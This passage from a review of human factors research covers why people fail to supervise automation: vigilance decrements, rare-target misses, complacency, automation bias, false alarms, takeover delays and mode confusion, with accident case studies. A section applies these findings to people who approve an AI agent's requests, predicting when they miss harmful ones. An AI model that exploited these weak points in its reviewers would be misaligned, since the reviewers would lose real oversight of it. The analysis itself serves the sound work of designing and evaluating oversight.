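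To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they mixed in the names of other animals as lures, which were similar enough to cause false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and only the growing caution remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think every reported loss can be dismissed, because Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older research. The shift towards caution is better established than the loss of sensitivity.

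### Why watching gets worse

According to the theory of depleted attention, attention is a limited resource that a demanding task uses up faster than it recovers. See considers this the explanation with the broadest support. It fits the finding that a faster stream of events makes the decrement worse, and participants' many reports that watching for rare signals is tiring and stressful. Blood flow in the brain also changes as performance falls. However, nobody has established what the resource physically is, so it is easy to invoke the theory whenever performance drops.

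Other researchers think the task is so dull that the observer's mind wanders. During these lapses the observer responds to nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate point out that signal detection measures can hardly distinguish this from an observer who has become both stricter and less sensitive. They describe a reanalysis of a large dataset in which lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

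The third explanation is that observers learn how often to expect signals. Training often includes many signals in a short time, so newly trained people expect too many when they start real work, then lower their expectations. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" in which this adjustment overshoots. An observer who becomes more cautious about reporting signals misses weak ones, concludes that signals are even rarer and becomes more cautious again. But this can't easily explain why Mackworth's participants recovered after a half-hour's rest, since they learned nothing during the rest about how often the pointer jumps.

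Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will be enough, since several of these processes may operate at the same time. The remedy depends on the process. Rest and a slower pace should help with depletion, and a more varied task should help with mind-wandering. If expectations are the problem, people need to know how often signals really occur and which ones they missed.

### Does this happen at work?

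According to See, studies with more realistic displays have not differed significantly from the laboratory results, though individual studies are less consistent. Researchers working with the North American air defence command inserted simulated aircraft into operators' live radar picture and found that performance declined with time on watch only on the midnight shift. See regards this as consistent with the laboratory results, but Mackworth's participants got worse even without a night shift.

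In another study, 42 closed-circuit television operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent lost concentration during the first half-hour, 60 per cent during the second and 50 per cent during the third. Ships' officers in a realistic bridge simulator reacted more slowly at the end of a four-hour watch than at the beginning. The researchers measured reactions with a separate vigilance test, so the result shows that the officers became less alert but not that they missed other ships.

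Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what people do at work. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance experiments, such as a lone observer, rare signals and a long session. They looked for these features in 69 tasks from research on drivers' vigilance. Tasks that formed part of normal driving had only 36 per cent of the features on average, although published descriptions left nearly half of the features unspecified.

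*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. A designer can therefore be more confident that people will miss some rare events than that they will miss more of them in the second hour.

### When targets are rare

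Rarity can cause people to miss targets even when they aren't tired. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and varied how often one disc was slightly larger, from 2 to 36 per cent of the displays. Hit and false-alarm rates both rose as targets became more common.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported a larger demonstration in 2005, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants looked for tools among overlapping objects on a cluttered background, taking as long as they liked over each picture. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

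Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people got used to pressing "no target" and sometimes pressed it just as they noticed one. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then tested harder pictures and found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. They attributed it mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, and found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback kept that criterion lower afterwards.

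Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped breast X-rays with known results into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When half the cases in a session had cancer, radiologists missed 12 per cent of the same cancers. At Newark airport in 2006, according to See, baggage screeners failed 20 of 22 tests by undercover agents carrying bombs and guns. Rarity may have contributed, but the agents had also hidden the weapons well, for instance under a bandage.

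### Relying on the machine

In the experiments described so far, people looked for signals themselves, but a supervisor usually watches a machine that also looks for problems and handles most of them. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this arrangement in 1993 with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to notice when the system failed to correct one.

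There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The system always corrected 14 of them for some participants and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose system had a constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose system varied caught about 82 per cent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions, however reliable the system was.

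The low figure is an example of automation complacency, which is too little checking of a machine that has so far been reliable. The participants could see the failures, as the second experiment shows, but they spent their attention on the jobs that needed it constantly. But Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, since someone who checks exactly as often as the machine's record justifies will still miss some. The automation in the experiment was unreliable by modern standards, failing at least twice every ten minutes.

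Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when the machine also gives advice. In their 1999 experiment, students flew another simple simulator, and half of them had an aid that told them when something needed a response. All the students also had gauges, which they knew were always correct. On six occasions the aid failed to report a real event. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

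This is called automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or failing to act when it gives none, despite other available evidence. The experiment compared the groups on events where the aid failed, so it doesn't show that people do worse with an aid overall. Students in a simulator also have little to lose, but Mosier and colleagues had found similar errors among airline pilots a year earlier.

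To see how these problems differ, suppose the agent that deletes old log files asks its user to approve 300 deletions one by one, and one of the files is a log from March that the company's lawyers need.

With a vigilance decrement, the user reads every request but misses the word "March" when that file comes up, though they would have noticed it among the first 20 requests. With complacency, the user answers email and approves requests without opening them because the agent has been right for weeks. With automation bias, the user approves the deletion because the agent labels the file "safe to delete", even though the lawyers' note to keep it is open on the screen.

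A break would help the first user. The second needs a reason to look, such as a recent mistake by the agent. The third might have kept the file if the agent had offered no opinion. In practice, a user who takes no action when the agent raises no concern may be showing complacency, automation bias or both. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two share a basis in how people allocate attention.

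### Why most warnings are false

Designers often add an alarm so that people don't have to watch constantly. Suppose an alarm detects 95 per cent of dangerous events and goes off in only 5 per cent of harmless cases. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 cases work out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
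| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The probability that an alarm is right is

95 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.9 per cent.

When the alarm sounds, danger is nearly nineteen times as likely as before, but harmless cases are so common that false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Detecting every dangerous event would raise the chance that an alarm is true only to 2.0 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent.

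Someone who answers every alarm makes about 54 checks for each dangerous event found. If a check takes five minutes, that is four and a half hours per event. Ignoring the alarm is reasonable if a missed event would cause less than four and a half hours of work. It may also be the best choice for someone with more urgent work. But anyone who always ignores the alarm misses all 95 of the events it detected, and 54 checks per event are worth making if one of those events could kill somebody.

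The person at the screen spends the five minutes, but a missed event often harms someone else, such as a customer or patient. People may also keep dismissing an alarm out of habit after the stakes rise. See lists the death of a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, after nursing staff had "tuned out" alarms for 20 minutes while the patient's heart slowed and finally stopped.

### The death in Tempe

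On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

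| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian in plain view ahead | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
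| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because it can no longer avoid the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB considered enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator streamed video on a phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of it, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

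The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash and called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which is consistent with complacency. A vigilance decrement fits less well, because the operator was looking away from the road rather than watching it and missing the hazard. But complacency is still an inference, because nobody can tell whether the same person would have put the phone away in a less reliable car, and streaming a video is a more deliberate choice than checking the road too seldom.

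The company relied on this one person for safety. Its engineers suppressed hard braking so that the car would not react to false alarms. This gave the machine a strict criterion for braking, and the operator had to catch what it missed. The engineers also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its cars. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

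The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Uber later stopped suppressing emergency braking and left Volvo's systems on. Both changes can protect a pedestrian even when the operator is looking away.

### What reviewers of requests should be expected to do

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions faces a similar stream of mostly harmless events. If the older findings carry over, then:

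1. Reviewers will miss a larger share of harmful requests when these are rarer, even at the start of a session, and will spend less time on each request.
2. They will miss more when they have other work to do at the same time.
3. They will check less after a long run of good behaviour by the agent, and more if its reliability visibly varies.
4. They will approve some harmful requests that they would have refused unaided if the agent or another program labels them safe.
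5. They will dismiss real warnings along with false ones if nearly all warnings are false.
6. They may miss more as a session goes on, especially if requests come quickly and they have to compare each one with rules held in memory. A break should help.

The sixth prediction is the least certain. Mackworth's result may carry over less easily to permission prompts, because his pointer kept moving whether or not anyone was watching, while a prompt interrupts the user and waits for an answer. The prevalence effect should carry over more easily, since Wolfe's participants also judged one item at a time at their own pace. The chance to correct a slip may reduce the effect if the agent's action can be undone.

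A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers notice rare errors. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent. To tell them apart, a researcher has to include requests known to be harmful, then count how many of those the reviewers approve and how many harmless requests they refuse. The test requests must also be rare, because many of them would change the reviewers' expectations and make the reviewers look more careful than they normally are.

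## What happens when a person has to take over from automation?

A supervisor who notices that a machine has failed has to work out what is wrong and do the machine's job, sometimes within seconds. People who have only been monitoring tend to do this more slowly or less well than people who were already in control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Experiments with students and accident reports are both evidence for it, but researchers disagree about whether trained professionals have more trouble taking over when a machine does more of their work.

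### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate.
2. The operator keeps what is left, which is to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.
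3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. Skill and knowledge fade without use, and the picture takes time to build.
5. Emergencies need more skill than usual, because the process is already misbehaving.
6. Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice that would have prepared them for it.

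Anyone can check the first two premises by looking at a plant, and premise 3 mostly describes what taking over involves. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical claims, and the conclusion depends most on premise 4.

Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. She inferred that experts who stop practising come to resemble beginners. But these studies compared different people, so they don't show how fast anyone forgets. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. As evidence, Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

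In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested premise 4 on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to fly by hand and scan the instruments held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that Bainbridge was more right about thinking skills than about manual ones, at least for pilots who had learned both thoroughly.

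Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day, using skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Another of her ironies is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This matters less for tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce, such as removing a nut from a bolt.

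Bainbridge's remedies depend on whether the process can be shut down and how quickly a failure develops. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, it should shut itself down. If it has to keep running, as an aircraft does, a person can take over provided they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If they have less time than that, they can gain some by using responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

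The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that was fixing the shop's tax bug. If it gets stuck while editing a copy of the program, it can stop, and the developer can take all afternoon to read the changes. But the developer has to understand its work quickly if it gets stuck halfway through altering the live customer database.

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to learn general strategies. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

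She also wanted automation to make its failures obvious, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot counteracted the resulting pull to one side until it no longer could. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

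### Losing the picture

Mica Endsley calls an up-to-date picture of what is happening situation awareness, and she divides it into three parts. A driver *perceives* brake lights ahead, *comprehends* that a queue has formed, and *projects* that the car will reach the queue just after the next bend. A driver who sees the lights without working out what they mean has only the first part.

Endsley measures all three parts of awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the displays and asking people questions. This keeps the measure of awareness separate from performance. Other researchers infer a loss of awareness from people's mistakes, but then it is circular to explain those mistakes by the loss of awareness.

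In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave students navigation problems to solve with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They compared five arrangements, in which the students worked unaided, received suggestions, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto the choice, or left everything to the system. When the system then failed and the students had to decide for themselves, those who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide.

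These students had also understood the situation less well, although they could still report the basic data. They seem to have kept watching, so simple inattention doesn't explain the result. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution supplied to them. They thought intermediate levels of automation might avoid much of the difficulty.

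*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty students played a simple game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

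Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two the game froze three times for questions about situation awareness.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out their decisions. One such level was "batch processing", in which the student queued several boxes and the computer eliminated them in turn. But after a failure, students who had used batch processing were slower to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. The same happened with "automated decision making", a much higher level of automation that also used a queue. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and so paid less attention to the present.

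Batch processing was only the third of the ten levels of automation, so a low level did not protect the students. The level mattered less than whether they had been working one step at a time or planning ahead.

Situation awareness also differed from the 1995 pattern. Students understood the state of the game better when the computer helped select boxes or selected them all itself, even under full automation. They had less to do and could spend the time watching the game. This may not carry over to work where people have other tasks, because they can spend the time on those instead.

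### The lumberjack pattern

By 2014 there were enough experiments to look for a general pattern. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled the 18 experiments mentioned in the section on levels. They expected a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

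The experiments measured such different things that Onnasch and colleagues compared only rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people recover best with low automation and worst with high. In all three pairs, recovery is worse at the higher level of automation, so τ is −1. It would be −1 whether the difference in recovery was half a second or half a minute, because τ measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large.

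| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made recovery worse, and the others found no effect or a slight improvement. The effect on workload is not reliably different from zero. The situation awareness result is weaker than it looks because Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness.

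They also found that the harm grows when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to recover matters.

This advice is sensible, but little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments reported how people performed after a complete breakdown, and Manzey worked on both. The boundary also fits poorly with the results for batch processing in Endsley and Kaber's game, where the students made all the choices and still recovered badly.

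Even a strong lumberjack effect would not be a reason to avoid automation. Let p be the probability that the automation fails on any one occasion, g the gain from more automation when it works and h the additional harm when it fails. More automation is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × g > p × h.

If the automation fails once in 1,000 occasions, adding more of it is a mistake only when the harm from that failure is more than 999 times the gain from each success. Harm that large is rare in office work, but in an aircraft one failure can kill everyone on board.

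### The nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the 18 experiments used students. They also argue that complex workplaces differ from laboratory tasks in kind, not just in degree, so nobody can predict what happens in those workplaces by scaling up simpler cases.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used data from licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the pressure relief system, following procedures by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

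More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve or change their workload, and their situation awareness rose. However, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports that the operators themselves described more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher levels of automation, as the lumberjack model predicts.

The same slides describe two related studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures, but most participants were engineers working alone, not licensed operators. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which they had not. After experts examined the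 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline was absent. They did not test a less automated plant for comparison, so the study can't show whether automation made any difference.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections to the study of licensed crews.

Most importantly, the valve failed but the procedure system kept helping the crew as intended, so nobody had to take over from the automation. The scenario was realistic, since real automation often goes wrong because of a fault in the equipment it depends on. But it tested whether automation helps people handle a fault in the plant, whereas the lumberjack model is about what happens when people lose that help.

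They also objected to how situation awareness was measured. Operators filled in a questionnaire rating how important various readings were, but an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also answered after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

The third objection concerned statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The study had only eight crews. If each crew worked under two conditions, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference between the conditions only if it was at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores. The study could easily miss a smaller effect that would still matter in a power station.

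The remaining objections were that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings. Ratings are weaker evidence than performance, but the operators were experienced and were asked about the exact problem in dispute.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They are right that a designer should not assume the student results apply in a control room. For example, most laboratory failures happen at random, while professionals can often learn when a machine is likely to fail. But the nuclear study is too small, and too different from a real takeover, to show that professionals are immune.

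The evidence for a general out-of-the-loop problem is stronger than the evidence that harm increases steadily with every level of automation. The claim that harm rises sharply once the machine selects the action has the weakest support. The next useful experiment would have professionals rely on a support system for a long time and then make the system itself fail.

### How long drivers need

Researchers who study automated driving measure takeovers more directly, by timing how long a driver takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation after the car asks for a takeover. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The average takeover took about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they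 had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

Drivers tend to take longer to resume control when they have more time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers were only monitoring and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in that time.

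These drivers weren't under pressure, so the slowest time doesn't show how long they would have needed in an emergency. But a designer who plans for the average driver leaves too little time for about half of all drivers. A safe time limit has to allow for the slowest drivers, and some will be asleep or ill and will not respond at all.

Drivers who respond quickly when taking over don't necessarily respond well. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A year later, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after a takeover. Drivers can therefore have both hands on the wheel and count as having taken over long before they are driving normally again.

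### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the trouble began, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

The aircraft stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

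| Time since the autopilot disconnected | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Flies level at 35,000 feet; ice crystals have probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switches itself off | One co-pilot takes the controls within about a second, then pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | Has climbed steeply and lost speed; the stall warning begins to sound without a break | The co-pilot sets high thrust and keeps pulling |
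| About 1 minute 5 seconds | Reaches its highest point, near 38,000 feet, and begins to fall | Neither co-pilot mentions a stall |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | Falls through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute; the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
| About 2 minutes 15 seconds | The stall warning starts again | The co-pilot has briefly lowered the nose |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | The crew have not identified the stall |

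An alarm alerted the crew that the automation had stopped, and a co-pilot responded almost at once. The airspeed readings began to return within half a minute. If the crew had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly the same, the aircraft would probably have kept flying.

The BEA attributed several steps in the accident to a failure to understand the situation. The co-pilots recognised that they had lost the airspeed readings but did not connect this with the relevant procedure, and nobody in the cockpit ever diagnosed the stall. In Endsley's terms, they perceived a lot of the data without comprehending it. The stall warning made this harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and returned when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action.

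The investigators attributed other steps to handling and training. The first control inputs were too large for that altitude and destabilised the aircraft. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. This is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the generation that comes after the manual operators than to the fading of skill in her fourth premise, since the co-pilots had never had much of this skill. The BEA also thought that surprise had disrupted how the two men worked together.

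The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Their crews also had to take over without warning, and none of the aircraft crashed.

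## Why do operators misread what an automated system is doing?

The crew of Air France 447 knew that their autopilot had switched itself off. In other accidents the autopilot was working normally, but the crew thought it was doing something else. These misunderstandings are usually about modes. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. Each part of a machine is in one mode at a time, so the state of a complex system is a list of modes. For example, an autopilot may be holding a heading, descending at a fixed rate and keeping the engines at idle, each of which is a separate mode.

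*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* points out that a car designed for one level of automation can operate in several modes within that level. The driver may misjudge which mode is active. This is called mode confusion, and it can lead to a mode error, in which the operator does something that would be right in a different mode from the one the machine is in.

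An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator didn't expect, or doesn't do something the operator expected. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), pilots generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays. For instance, they may notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started descending. By then they may have little time to recover.

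### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and its flight management system, a computer that can fly a whole route once the crew has entered it. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. These figures could be too high, because pilots who had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

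In 28 of their incident reports, the pilots described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed out of its permitted range. The system then stopped following that rate and switched to another mode to bring the airspeed back within range.

Sarter and Woods next tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse on these:

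| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, when the automatic throttle will restore power unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 included disconnecting it without prompting, and one of them didn't know why it was necessary |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both, and 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
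| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 7 of 20 knew no method, and another 7 gave at least one that worked and one that didn't |
| Start an automatic approach, which requires setting a lower altitude first | 8 of 20 didn't set it, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level |

Near the end of the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The only sign on the display was that some symbols had disappeared.

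Most of these tests measured what pilots knew or could predict, so they don't show how often pilots miss a mode change in ordinary flight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a later, more direct study in which researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight. The researchers also altered some of the mode indications to see whether the pilots noticed. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings much more than the mode indications. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, and often missed automatic changes.

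### One input, two outcomes

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in *Pilot autopilot interaction*, represent a machine as a set of states with arrows for the transitions between them. A simplified version of their diagram shows how an operator can press the right button and still get the wrong result:

```
      THE MACHINE                      THE OPERATOR'S MODEL

               C true
             +--------> [2]
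[1]-- press -+                         [1]-- press --> [2]
             +--------> [3]
               C false
```

An operator's model of a machine may leave out a condition, inside the machine or in its surroundings, that determines which state a button press produces. The model predicts correctly as long as that condition is true, so the operator may use it for years without finding the gap. When the condition is false, the same press puts the machine in a state the model doesn't include, while the operator believes it is in the usual one.

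To predict what an input will do, the operator has to be able to distinguish any two situations in which that input has different effects. The display therefore has to show the condition that differs between those situations, and the operator has to look at the display and know that the condition matters.

In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without expecting this to change the mode. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, so the new selection also triggered "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

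### The Strasbourg crash

On the night of 20 January 1992, another A320, operated by the French airline Air Inter, was approaching Strasbourg. The crew planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the pilots used the same knob and display window to set either an angle or a rate of descent, and a button switched between the two modes.

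| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| The window shows | −3.3 | −33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees downwards | 3,300 feet per minute downwards |
| Rate of descent | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Height lost in 45 seconds | About 600 feet | About 2,500 feet |

The figure of 800 feet per minute comes from the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. The two modes are related by

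rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle),

so 800 feet per minute at 3.3 degrees implies a speed of about 137 knots. At that speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute has a slope of about 13 degrees.

The aircraft descended from 5,000 feet at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. In the diagram's terms, the crew's input was dialing in the descent, and C was whether the angle mode was on. The crew could have told whether it was on, but only by reading the mode's name on a small label near the number or noticing a decimal point.

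The French Commission of Investigation thought the crew had probably confused the modes, but couldn't prove it (*Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile*, 1993). It considered a fault in the control panel possible but very unlikely. Either way, the crew didn't correct the steep descent. The commission noted that they had changed their planned approach late, communicated badly and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The aircraft also had no system to warn them that they were about to hit the ground.

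### Changes that nobody commanded

If the inquiry's main explanation is right, the Strasbourg pilots failed to change a mode or changed it wrongly. At Bangalore, the pilot's input changed the mode as a side effect. Modes can also change without any input, for example when an aircraft reaches its target altitude or the system has to keep it from flying too slowly.

People are more likely to miss a mode change they didn't command. A pilot who presses a button expects a change and knows when and where to look for it. An automatic change can come while the pilot is doing something else, often during a busy climb or descent, and the only sign may be a few new letters on a display. To look at the right moment, the pilot has to know what conditions trigger a mode change and keep track of whether they are met. Mumaw therefore treats good monitoring as largely a matter of knowing how the system behaves.

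This explanation has more support than any estimate of the difference between how often pilots miss commanded and uncommanded changes. Sarter and Woods did not compare the two rates, and the eye-tracking study found lapses with both kinds of change.

### Which remedies helped?

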